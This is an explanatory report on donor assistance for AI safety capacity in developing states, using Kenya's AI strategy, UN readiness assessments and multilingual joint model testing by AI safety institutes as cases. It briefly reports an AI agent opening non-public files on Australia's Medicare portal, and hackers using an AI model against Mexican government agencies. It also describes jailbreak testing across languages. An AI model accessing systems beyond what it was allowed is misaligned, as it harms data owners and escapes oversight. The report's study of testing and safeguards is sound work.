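# International Assistance for AI Safety Capacity in Developing States

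## What AI safety assistance is and why donors need to coordinate

International assistance for AI safety is help that states, international bodies, foundations and companies give governments in dealing with the risks of artificial intelligence. Most recipients are low- and middle-income countries. Their ministries, banks and hospitals use AI systems, but companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), created by the UN General Assembly in 2025. The recipients therefore have to supervise products made by companies outside their jurisdiction, and they usually begin with few specialists and little money.

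Capacity-building is help that gives a country the people, institutions, laws and equipment to do a task itself. Technical assistance is the part of it that comes as advice, training or seconded experts (specialists whom one employer lends to another). A week of lectures by a visiting engineer is technical assistance, but whether it builds capacity depends on what the officials can do after the engineer leaves.

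AI safety capacity is a state's ability to test AI systems, to set and enforce rules for them, and to detect and respond to AI incidents. For example, a team at an East African telecoms regulator might take a chatbot on sale in the country, ask it in Swahili to write messages for a mobile-money scam, and record how often it complies. One reason to run such tests locally is that, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse.

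General AI capacity is the compute, data, skills and models that a country needs to use or build AI, whether or not anyone addresses safety. One example is a university computing cluster where local researchers train a model to recognise maize disease. General capacity overlaps with AI safety capacity, since both require engineers and some computing power. But turning a cluster into a testing laboratory also requires someone to decide to test and someone with the legal authority to act on a bad result.

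The distinction matters for tracking funding because most "AI capacity-building" is general. The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers by compute, data, skilled workforce, international collaboration, national strategy and the size of the digital economy. Descriptions of the higher tiers mention legal safeguards, and the paper recommends training for regulators. But the criteria do not include the ability to test a model or handle an incident, so a country could climb several tiers without acquiring that ability.

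### Forms of help and who provides it

Assistance comes in six main forms, and one project often combines several.

- Training for officials, regulators and technical staff. The AI Skills Coalition of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, works on this.
- Policy advice, where outside experts help a government draft a strategy, a law or a set of purchasing rules.
- Grants, which the recipient does not repay.
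- Loans, which it does, usually for infrastructure and usually from a development bank.
- In-kind contributions: staff time, computing access, data or training places instead of money.
- Joint testing, in which staff from two or more countries evaluate the same AI system together. The usual partner is an AI safety institute, a public body that evaluates advanced AI systems and develops methods for doing so.

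The providers differ in what they can offer. Donor states' aid agencies and private foundations mostly provide grants and advisers. UN bodies offer advice and a standing presence in the country, but depend on others for much of their money. Development banks can lend on a scale the others cannot match. AI companies can give away computing credits and access to their models, but in doing so the companies help train the people who will supervise them.

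Cyber security assistance has already combined financing with advice. Between 2021 and 2024, the World Bank (2025) gave the Kyrgyz Republic money and technical assistance to set up a government incident response team, which receives reports of cyber incidents, warns those affected and coordinates the repair. In Ghana, it helped to establish a national team and a Cyber Security Authority, and people have used the resulting cybercrime reporting contact point more than 50,000 times. The public therefore found the service, but the figure does not measure how many reports led to any result.

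The form of finance also affects which tasks are funded. Private investors want a return on their loans, and the United Nations describes borrowing from them as extremely challenging for countries in the two lowest tiers. Unlike a data centre, which can at least charge its users, a testing team earns no revenue, so in a poor country it will probably depend on the national budget, grants or borrowed staff.

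### How large the need is

In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states, or about 114 governments, had no national AI strategy. Among the least developed countries, the share was 84 per cent. The United Nations took these figures from an index maintained by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. A strategy is a rough proxy for safety capacity, because many strategies deal mainly with growth and skills, and many governments with a strategy have not yet written a clear plan for carrying it out.

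A more direct and more dramatic measure is the number of incident response teams. Before a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries had 500 teams and low-income countries had six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). He cited the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which makes a narrower claim. It reports that high-income countries host more than 500 teams, while six low-income *countries* have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the main international association in the field. The first figure counts teams and the second counts countries, and a poor country may well have a team that never joined the association.

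The comparison is also getting old, since the Bank took it from *Digital First Responders* (de Salins and Collett, 2024). But the gap remains under a different count. World Bank experts cited in Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience* say that only 20 per cent of low-income countries have a fully functional team. These teams handle cyber incidents in general, and they may not be able to investigate an AI system that wrongly cuts off welfare payments.

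Attackers already use AI against governments. According to the World Bank, hackers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in attacks on Mexican government agencies in December 2025 and took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

Rules also need staff to enforce them. In a survey reported by the World Bank, 43 per cent of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, against 15 per cent in high-income countries. Money would not solve everything, because a company can threaten to leave even a country that has the law, regulator and tribunal to fine it. In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta, the owner of Facebook, for breaches of consumer, data protection and privacy law, and Meta then said it might leave the Nigerian market. A small country acting alone has less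 bargaining power, which is one argument for regional enforcement.

In the broadest statement of the problem, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that most member states depend on systems they cannot "build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". The panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, released their preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), and a full report is due in 2027. The finding is a broad expert judgement rather than a count of countries, but two details in the same report make it useful for planning assistance.

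The panel includes many advanced economies among the countries unable to assess the most capable models. The donors with money are therefore not always the donors with expertise, and several of them may end up hiring the same few specialists. Access is also a problem. Developers have privileged access to their own systems, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Training cannot fix this, because even a well-trained unit in a small ministry would still need a contract, a law or a friendly safety institute to get access to the model.

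### The Medicare incident

In 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with software tools) opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only months later, even though Australia is a rich country with a national cyber security centre. What would a state with a fraction of Australia's cyber security staff have needed?

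To notice the intrusion without outside help, the ministry would have needed a portal that records who opens which file, storage for those records, and a person who reads them and can recognise automated behaviour. Otherwise, the developer would have to tell it, which requires a legal or contractual duty to notify and an official whose address the developer has. If a ministry keeps its logs for 30 days and the warning comes after four months, the ministry's own evidence will be gone.

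To respond, it would have needed someone with the authority to take the portal offline, a technician to fix the vulnerability, a lawyer to decide whom to inform, and a channel for demanding the developer's record of what the agent did. The first three are part of ordinary cyber security, but the channel to the developer is specific to AI and is the hardest for a small state to set up alone.

At the Bridgetown summit, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country. She also said that her government needs an off switch, and wanted it as a condition of purchase. Such a condition could work for systems that a government buys, but it would not cover an agent that arrives over the internet from a company with which the government has no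 contract. The duty to notify looks more valuable in that case.

### How aid comes to overlap and leave gaps

Donors tend to duplicate each other's work unintentionally, because each answers to its own parliament or board, has to show results within its own budget period, and trusts its own analysis over a rival's. So each is inclined to begin with a readiness assessment (a structured review of a country's AI laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure) and then to offer projects that finish on schedule, such as a workshop, a draft strategy or a pilot. The result is fragmentation, meaning many small, separate aid projects in one field, each with its own rules, reports and contacts. As announcements of AI capacity-building multiply, the United Nations expects duplicated administration and expertise, competition between funds, and many pilots that nobody extends.

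The same incentives explain the gaps. Night shifts, log storage and a tester's salary in the fourth year are ongoing expenses, so they give donors no completed project to publicize. The World Bank advises governments to fund regulators over several years for stability, but project aid tends to be short-term.

Donors can also miss whole countries. In 2025 a summit in Kigali resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund for Africa. The United Nations calculated that even if that fund covered all 54 African states, recent announcements might still miss 48 vulnerable states in other regions, ten of them least developed countries. Several of the announcements had no clearly identified source of funding.

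An invented example shows the burden on the recipient. Suppose a ministry's AI unit has five people who each work 220 days a year, or 1,100 working days in total, and ten donors support it. Each year, every donor sends a mission that takes the unit 20 working days of preparation and meetings, requires a report in its own format that takes 15 days, and generates another 10 days of calls and paperwork. Together, the ten donors take up 450 days, about 41% of the unit's working time. Under a joint arrangement, the donors would send two larger missions, accept one common report and name a single contact.

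| Invented example: working days per year | Ten donors separately | Ten donors jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 200 | 60 |
| Reports | 150 | 25 |
| Calls and paperwork | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 450 | 105 |
| Share of the unit's time | 41% | 10% |

Acting separately, the donors take up the equivalent of two of the unit's five full-time officials. The numbers are arbitrary, but even if every number in the first column were halved, donors would still take up a fifth of the unit's year. The damage is likely to be worse than the percentage alone, because missions want to meet the one or two people who understand the technology, who would otherwise be running tests.

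Some overlap among donors is useful because a government with several donors can turn down a bad offer and keeps some support if one of them leaves. Coordination also takes time, and donors who agree among themselves can make joint proposals that a small ministry finds hard to refuse.

### The Paris Declaration and what donors did with it

Aid agencies have known about this problem for decades. In 2005 more than a hundred governments and organisations endorsed the Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness, which contains five principles. Three of them bear directly on the example above. Country ownership means that the recipient state sets the priorities that donors then support. Alignment means that donors work through the recipient's own strategies, institutions and procedures instead of building parallel ones. Harmonisation means that donors simplify and share their arrangements with each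 other, for instance through joint missions and common reports. (The other two are managing for results and mutual accountability.)

The signatories missed most of their targets for 2010. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, surveyed 78 recipients for *Aid Effectiveness 2005–10* (2011) and found that the signatories had met one of thirteen. That target concerned coordinated technical cooperation, which is mildly encouraging, since much AI safety assistance is technical cooperation. Donors carried out about one in five missions jointly, against a target of two in five. An independent evaluation in 2011 judged that donors, with some exceptions, had shown less commitment than recipients to changing their own systems. A monitoring round published in 2019 found that donors' projects had become less aligned with recipients' priorities since 2016.

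AI adds two difficulties. First, donors are meant to align their aid with a recipient's own strategy, but in 2024 more than four in five of the least developed countries had no AI strategy. A donor that helps write one may be choosing the priorities it will later claim to follow. Second, country ownership, which lets recipients set their own priorities, can conflict with safety. The United Nations reports growing demand for help with national strategies, digital public infrastructure and start-ups. A government is entitled to prefer a computing cluster to a testing team, and a donor that cares about safety then has to persuade it or pay for both.

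Donors can coordinate through three main arrangements, which differ in how much control each donor gives up. In a pooled fund, several donors pay into one account that makes grants under common rules, so the recipient faces one set of procedures but each donor loses visible credit for the project. A coordination platform is a forum where funders share plans and divide work while each keeps control of its own money. A clearing house matches a country's request for help with a donor or provider. This suits the principle of ownership because it starts from what the recipient wants, but it can only match requests that ministry staff had the time and knowledge to write.

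## Kenya: readiness assessments, a national strategy and many donors

Kenya published a national AI strategy in March 2025, nine months after UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, presented a readiness assessment of the country. Four foreign funders supported the drafting. The government thanked them by name and listed who sat on its committees, so outsiders can trace how the assistance led from the assessment to the strategy. The strategy includes an AI safety institute, but eighteen months after the strategy's launch, the institute does not seem to have a public budget.

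### How UNESCO assesses a country

In 2021 UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and asked UNESCO for a way to check how ready a country is to carry it out. Its *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) is a long questionnaire with instructions on who should answer it. An assessment has four steps.

1. The country forms a national team with members from government, universities, companies and civil society, along with UNESCO staff.
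2. An independent consultant or research organisation gathers the answers. Public datasets supply many of the numbers, and officials answer other questions.
3. Companies and civil society groups add information in workshops, according to the website indicelatam.cl.
4. The findings go into a country report, and UNESCO's experts and the government draw up a roadmap of reforms.

The questions fall under five headings: law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. Ten of the legal questions are about the national AI strategy. UNESCO asks, for instance, whether the strategy has a detailed implementation plan, a body to lead the work and a budget for its measures, and whether anyone has checked if it works. UNESCO publishes the findings but does not rank countries.

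UNESCO counts the ability to assess AI systems as part of a country's capacity, but none of the questionnaire's headings, which range from procurement law to labour markets, is about testing models or handling AI incidents. The closest are "online safety and integrity of speech" and "public sector capacity". A ministry could probably complete the questionnaire without learning whether anyone in the country can test a chatbot.

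The quality of an assessment also depends on who gathers the answers, because officials are describing their own government. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* reports that UNESCO worked with the law firm Ikigai Law on its 2026 report on India and drew on consultations with more than 600 people. Few small states could organise anything on that scale, and UNESCO adapts each assessment to the money available.

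### UNDP's assessments and the overlap

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) offers a similar service. Its *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment* has three parts: the government as an enabler of AI, the government as a user of AI, and ethics. It covers infrastructure, skills, data, support for innovation, the government's strategy and technical ability, and mechanisms for accountability and safety. UNDP also describes an AI Readiness Assessment with the same three parts, whose ethics part follows UNESCO's norms. The two assessments may be the same tool.

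UNESCO's assessment starts from what a state promised in the Recommendation, so it includes topics such as culture, gender and the environment, while UNDP's starts from what a government can do with AI. UNDP also advises governments on improving their position in the Government AI Readiness Index, a ranking by the consultancy Oxford Insights, which gives ministers a reason to fix whatever the index measures.

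UNDP and UNESCO both need information about a country's computing infrastructure, skills, data, AI strategy and rules on accountability. UNDP calls its tool a complement to UNESCO's, which is fair for the ethics part. But a ministry that agreed to both assessments would have to gather many of the same facts twice unless the agencies shared them. A third UN body, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), began its own readiness project in 2024, and ITU's *AI Ready* (2026) is the second report on it.

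UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 Landscape Assessments completed between 2024 and 2026, with ten more under way. About 50 countries are working with UNESCO's method, 14 of them in Latin America, according to indicelatam.cl. The two counts are not directly comparable, because UNESCO's includes countries that have not finished and UNDP's covers only the Landscape Assessment.

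Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, has called for shared evidence and common standards for monitoring and evaluation. A shared country file would be an easy first step for the three agencies.

### What the assessments found in Kenya

UNESCO presented its report on Kenya at a regional forum in June 2024. Kenya was the first country in Eastern Africa to reach that point, according to UNESCO (2024). The forum called for an East African mechanism to coordinate follow-up to such reports.

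*Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (Government of Kenya, 2025) summarises the results. Kenya has a 2019 data protection law that covers automated decisions, but it has no comprehensive regulation of AI. Demand for AI skills far exceeds supply, and research needs more money and better coordination. The strategy also gives Kenya's scores in the 2023 Oxford Insights index, which lead to similar conclusions. The scores deserve some caution, because the same figure (40.19 per cent) appears for both infrastructure and government readiness, and one of the two is probably a copying error.

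The government then collected its own evidence through interviews, focus groups, town hall meetings and an online survey with respondents from 17 of the country's 47 counties. Much of this evidence repeated earlier findings by UNESCO and Oxford Insights that Kenya had too few specialists, poor data and no AI-specific rules. Kenya therefore spent money and officials' time identifying the same gaps in general AI capacity about three times. The strategy cites no UNDP assessment, so the country at least avoided a fourth.

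The extra work was useful for understanding safety needs. Several interviewees wanted platforms for testing AI in Kenya and a definition of AI safety that fits the Global South. The government's summaries of the two earlier exercises contain nothing on testing or AI incidents. The interviews also suggest that the number of people trained may be a poor measure of expertise. Participants said that more than 40,000 Kenyans had received AI training, yet the strategy still describes a "huge shortage" of experts who can design and train models.

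### What the strategy contains on safety

Most of the strategy concerns general AI capacity. The government wants Kenya to become a regional leader in AI research and its commercial use, so the three main pillars are infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. The safety measures are spread across three of the seven themes.

- Under governance, the government plans safety standards, safety audits to enforce them, and a national AI risk and safety institute. It also plans regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.
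- Under infrastructure, it plans a task force for AI-specific threats and systems to detect such threats in critical sectors.
- Under ethics, it plans compulsory ethical impact assessments for AI in the public sector, and a channel through which citizens can complain about AI.

This list is better than one would expect from the UNESCO summary, because it covers testing, enforcement and incident response. Kenya also takes part in joint model testing with other governments, so a new institute would have partners from the start.

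The strategy's tables have columns for objectives, flagship projects, outcomes and indicators, but none for cost or the agency responsible. Some infrastructure projects, such as three large data centres and a semiconductor factory, are due within five years, but the safety institute has no deadline. The threat task force is supposed to sit inside a national cybersecurity centre that was itself only a proposal, so it cannot start until the government has set up the centre.

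Some of the indicators would also be misleading. The government would measure progress on safety standards by the number of policies and regulations adopted, which it could increase without testing any AI systems. It would measure progress on ethics by a fall in reported incidents of unsafe or harmful AI. But a working complaints channel should increase reports at first, because people would have somewhere to send them. This indicator would therefore give an agency a reason not to publicize the channel.

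The strategy does not mention any duty on foreign developers to tell Kenya about incidents like the Medicare intrusion. Kenya could still add one for the systems it buys, since the strategy promises new guidelines on public purchases of AI.

### Who paid, and who coordinates

The European Union and BMZ, Germany's development ministry, financed the strategy through GIZ, the agency that runs most German aid projects. Advisers from FAIR Forward, GIZ's AI programme, took part throughout, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*. The government also thanks Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), but doesn't specify what each paid for. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network, ran the project.

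| Funder or provider | Activity | Date | Sum named in the strategy | Overlap or omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Readiness assessment | Presented June 2024 | None | Overlaps with the Oxford Insights index and the strategy's own research |
| EU and Germany (BMZ), through GIZ | Money and technical advice for the strategy | Published March 2025 | None | Two funders share one channel, so little overlap |
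| Canada (IDRC) | Support for the strategy | By March 2025 | None | Role unclear |
| United Kingdom (FCDO) | Support for the strategy | By March 2025 | None | Role unclear |
| Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company | Green data infrastructure and local language models | Commitment made by March 2025 | $1 billion | General AI capacity only |
| No funder named | Safety institute, audits and threat task force | Planned for 2025–2030 | None | Omission |

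The only large sum in the table comes from companies and pays for computing and models. Aid money paid mainly for documents, and no one funds the safety work.

Drafting the strategy was nevertheless one of the better-coordinated efforts. Four funders backed a single national document instead of each commissioning its own, which is roughly what the Paris Declaration means by harmonisation. Coordination looks worse elsewhere. The government reports that its interviewees saw "limited coordination" among donors to the AI sector. That is one phrase in a long summary, with no projects or donors named, so it is hard to know how much work donors duplicated.

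The evidence is mixed on whether the funders also chose the priorities. GIZ had four people on the 24-member working group that helped to draft the strategy, while the ministry in charge had three. Microsoft had one, although it stood to gain from the infrastructure plans. This representation raises concerns about country ownership. However, participants in earlier workshops elected the working group, and ministry officials held seven of the eight seats on the steering committee. Some of the priorities also seem to be Kenya's own. The government wants to keep more data inside the country and to favour local AI products in public purchasing, and a European donor would have been unlikely to suggest either.

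A more serious weakness is how the drafters ranked the groups they consulted. They rated foreign aid agencies high on both interest and influence and concluded that funders "must be involved". They rated regulators low on interest and advised only keeping them informed. Those regulators include the Data Protection Commissioner, the central bank and the national cybercrime committee, all of which would have to act on a bad test result. One regulator, the Kenya Bureau of Standards, did have a member on the working group. The listed funders included the US aid agency USAID, which the United States shut down a few months later.

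The Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy leads the strategy, according to the OECD.AI Policy Navigator's entry *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026). That makes it the natural coordinator of donors, but the strategy does not give this job to any unit within the ministry, so a donor has no obvious office to ask whether someone else is already paying for safety audits. Appointing one official to keep a public list of projects, amounts and end dates would cost very little, and such a list would have provided the information in the table above.

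Few figures have been published for the period since the launch. Njaaga (2026), in *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*, reported that carrying out the strategy requires 152 billion shillings, or about $1.2 billion. This total is an estimate of need rather than a funding commitment, and it does not appear in the strategy. Germany's deputy ambassador pledged continued support at the launch, but the pledge quoted by BMZ Digital.Global does not include an amount. The government plans a national AI fund, with money from the National Research Fund, but its grants would support AI development. A testing team would have to compete with start-ups for them or find money elsewhere.

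### Jamaica and the African Union

Like Kenya, Jamaica has a UNESCO assessment, but as a small island state it is in a different position. The *UNESCO Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report for Jamaica*, from the Office of the Prime Minister, identifies the country's data protection laws and growing digital access as strengths, and research and infrastructure as areas to strengthen. UNESCO's findings in Kenya were similar. But Jamaica is not in Africa, so neither the African Union's advisers nor the proposed $60 billion fund for Africa will help it act on the findings. It also cannot offer investors a gateway to a region as large as Kenya's.

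Jamaica may get help through Caribbean bodies, so this does not prove that donors neglect it, but it suggests how duplication and neglect can occur together. UNESCO will assess almost any member state that asks, while funding for the next step tends to go to regional programmes and large markets. Kenyan officials may therefore take part in a third survey of their country's AI skills while Jamaican officials are still looking for a first funder.

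The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024 that proposes creating national AI councils and testing AI systems before use. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), technical assistance from the African Union had enabled 22 member states to begin drafting their own strategies by April 2025. If so, this would be among the widest-reaching programmes of its kind, since it would have helped two fifths of the union's members.

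The claim needs better evidence, however. ITU does not list the 22 countries, and the only document it cites nearby dates from August 2024, too early to show what had happened by the following April. The number is plausible, since CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, from a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, counts Kenya as the 16th African country with a strategy, which would leave 39 members without one. But "begin drafting" could mean anything from holding a first meeting to producing a full text.

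Earlier counts of this kind were also generous. In a UNESCO survey published in 2021, 13 of 32 African governments said they had launched AI strategies. The drafters of Kenya's strategy found only three that were publicly available, from Egypt, Rwanda and Mauritius.

Kenya's record barely supports the claim either. The government used the continental strategy as a reference but did not thank the African Union for assistance, and the drafters listed the union among the groups to keep informed. Kenya had finished its strategy by April 2025, so it was probably not one of the 22. The African Union could settle the question by publishing the list, with the date and form of the help each country received.

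### Do assessments and strategies change anything?

A sceptic would say that donors like assessments and strategies because they are cheap and finish on time, and that the recipient gets another document but no additional testers.

Kenya's record gives this objection considerable support. A government task force studied AI in 2019. The digital master plan for 2022 to 2032 called for an AI strategy. UNESCO's 2024 assessment found a need for AI-specific regulation, and the 2025 strategy called for a national AI policy, followed by an AI law "as AI matures in Kenya". Four months later, the University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) still described the lack of responsive regulation as an obstacle. Over six years, each document led mainly to the next. The Kenya Bureau of Standards issued a draft code of practice for AI in April 2024, two months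 before UNESCO presented its report, so at least one practical measure did not need the assessment.

Kenya's strategy also does poorly on UNESCO's own checklist. It has an ethical component, and the government consulted widely, but the strategy does not allocate a budget to its measures or name a body to lead implementation. Neither the government nor its funders fixed these gaps before the launch, although both are covered by the checklist.

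Defenders of readiness assessments reply that a country cannot ask for help until it knows what it needs. A clearing house could not match a request as general as "Help us with AI safety" with a provider. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* reports that an assessment in Malawi pointed to safe testing as one of the foundations for responsible use, alongside data stewardship, skills and computing power, which is at least a start on a specific request. UNDP also quotes a colleague in Sri Lanka who credits the Landscape Assessment with significant contributions to the country's AI strategy, though a UNDP employee is not a fully independent source. A written plan can also survive a change of minister, which Kenya had while it was drafting its strategy.

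This reply also has some merit. Kenyan interviewees asked for testing platforms, and the strategy then proposed a safety institute and safety audits. Anyone who wants to support AI safety in Kenya can now point to a project that the government has endorsed. But the project came from the strategy and the interviews behind it, and hardly from the readiness assessment. It is also impossible to know whether Kenya would have proposed an institute anyway, since the strategy's drafters had studied Britain's 2023 safety summit and the institutes that followed from it.

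UNDP seems aware that strategies can stall. In a presentation on its AI work, it promises to pair them with "quick wins to maintain momentum". These may keep ministers interested, but they will not fund salaries for testers. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* offers a more useful idea, arguing that readiness means something different once AI is already in use. An assessment should then look at what agencies are buying, whom they depend on and where risks are appearing. For Kenya, where banks, hospitals and government offices already use AI, that would be more valuable than a fourth estimate of the skills gap.

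On balance, the case for another general assessment of Kenya is very weak. A strategy is justified only if it produces requests that someone can fund, and Kenya's has not yet done so. For example, a donor that wanted to pay for the safety institute would first have to find out where it would sit, how many people it would employ and what powers it would have.

A donor could act on a request for, for example, four testers and a lawyer at an existing regulator for four years. They would have the authority to test the local-language maternal health chatbot that the government is considering before the health ministry releases it, and to delay the release if the advice is dangerous. The funders of a strategy could set aside part of their money for a first project like this. The ministry would then have a reason to work out the details before the launch, and the donors would still be involved a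 year after it.

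## Safety testing with AI safety institutes

Four testers checking whether the Kenyan health ministry's maternal health chatbot is safe would need access to the chatbot, test questions in the languages mothers speak, people who can grade the answers, some computing power, and a public body with the authority to act on a bad result. AI safety institutes in richer countries have been building expertise in this kind of testing since 2023, and an international network lets them compare methods. Kenya is the network's only low- or middle-income member.

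### What a test requires

A supplier makes a chatbot by adding instructions, reference documents and filters to a language model, and each addition can make the answers safer or more dangerous. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has therefore published advice on testing whole systems in realistic conditions, as well as the models inside them, according to the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). As the buyer, the ministry can require access to the whole system in its contract. It cannot do this for a general-purpose chatbot that women use on their own phones, so its testers would have to pay for access. For closed models, that can cost thousands of dollars, according to Dias's brief *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, published by the non-profit Partnership on AI in February 2026.

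The questions take time to prepare because translating an English test is not enough. A well-known benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) for social bias covers age, disability, gender, race, religion and several other traits, but not caste. Dias describes how evaluators adapted it for India before they could start testing. They went through the question templates by hand, removing, changing or adding some, and hired people to check that the templates made sense locally. They also machine-translated the templates into seven Indian languages, had human translators correct the results, and devised new ways of scoring.

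Published research offers few ready-made tests for small languages. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) screened 370,000 papers and found 2,024 relevant studies. It concluded that benchmarks still focus mainly on high-resource languages, those with plenty of digital text for training models, and called for tests that reflect local culture.

Someone then has to grade the answers. A chatbot may begin with a refusal and go on to recommend a dangerous dose anyway, and a grader who reads Swahili poorly could miss it. Evaluators often use another AI model as the grader because it is cheap and fast. According to the survey *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), researchers who tried this with GPT-4 found its grades fairly consistent outside English, but biased compared with human judgments in low-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. Newer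 models may grade better, but a ministry can only check this for its own languages by having people grade some of the same answers.

The survey also describes a way to check automated graders in different languages. Native speakers graded 1,000 machine-written summaries in ten languages, and the researchers then measured how well AI models could do the same job. A testing team could run a smaller version of this test and use the automated grader only for languages in which it mostly agreed with the human graders.

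Human grading is affordable. Suppose the team asks a chatbot 500 questions in one language and two people grade every answer, each taking three minutes per answer, for a total of 50 hours. Testing eight new versions or products a year, each in five languages, would take 2,000 hours. That is slightly more than one full-time job, though the ministry would have to divide the work among people who speak different languages.

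Asking fewer questions saves money but makes the result less precise. If the chatbot fails 50 of 500 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true failure rate is about 8 to 13 per cent. If it fails 10 of 100, the interval is about 6 to 17 per cent. If an update then reduced the failures from ten to six, the team could not tell whether the chatbot had improved or the drop was due to chance.

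Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle for this kind of test than the literature suggests. Many of the practitioners Dias interviewed considered it a major challenge, and only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI. But a supplier's chatbot runs on the supplier's machines, and an ordinary laptop can send it 500 questions. Testers need specialised chips, which they can rent, mainly when they run a model themselves or automate very large tests. Testing in many low-resource languages would cost somewhat more per question than testing in English. Companies bill by the token, a fragment of text, and Tech Policy Press' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* explains that many of these languages need more tokens for the same content.

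The authority to act on test results is easy to overlook because it is not a technical requirement. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to settle first which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. They can then start with a light test and test more thoroughly only if it reveals a problem. For the Kenyan chatbot, the ministry would have to agree before the test what failure rate would delay the release and which official would order the delay. Otherwise the argument about whether a 10 per cent failure rate is acceptable will start after the minister has announced a launch date.

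### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission statement* (2024) lists founders from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They included "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, which presumably allowed Kenya to join without an institute of its own.

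The ten members were still the same in 2026. India and Brazil are not members, although Dias reports that they have the most ChatGPT users after the United States, with 16 and 5.8 per cent of visitors respectively.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) pointed out that the new name leaves out "safety". The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK also became the network's coordinator.

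The network's members exchange measurement methods, which are of little use to a developing state unless it has testers. They also share advice and run tests together, but their published plans for further work concern best practices, particularly for testing AI agents, not grants or training places for non-members.

The network met in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference, after completing its first best-practice guidance. The guidance covers four tasks: choosing a test's aim and a suitable benchmark, keeping results comparable, getting the best performance a model is capable of, and keeping logs and fixing errors. The members wrote it for third-party evaluators, which are organisations independent of the developer. A university group in Accra or Dhaka could follow it without joining the network.

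Comparable results may prove the most useful part of joint testing for poor countries. If one institute lets a model reason at length before it answers and another cuts it off early, their results will differ even though the model is the same, and a regulator in a third country would not know which to believe. Common test settings would make results from abroad easier to use.

Regulators abroad can only use what the institutes disclose. Canada's institute argues for disclosing an evaluation's purpose and method but withholding dangerous details, such as test data on chemical weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. Withholding these details is sensible, because publishing them would help attackers and could let test questions leak into the training data of future models, but it means outsiders have to take part of the result on trust.

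### The joint test in ten languages

Network members have tested models together, including in an exercise on language that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led and presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants. The United States is the only network member not named as a leader or participant.

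According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the leaders of the testing wanted to find out whether and how results change with the language of the test. They also wanted a common method.

The participants tested models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu for five kinds of harm: violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of privacy, breaches of intellectual property, and jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around a model's safeguards. *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives*, a statement by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), lists these languages and harms and says the exercise was held because developers train and test mainly in English, which may leave gaps in other languages.

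The participants' full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate sections on how well safeguards worked, how good the refusals were, and how well the graders performed. Grader performance matters because a weak grader can make a dangerous model look safe or a safe one look dangerous. The annexes contain guidelines for translators and for the people who label answers, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable responses. Individual chapters on the nine languages other than English take up about 40 pages.

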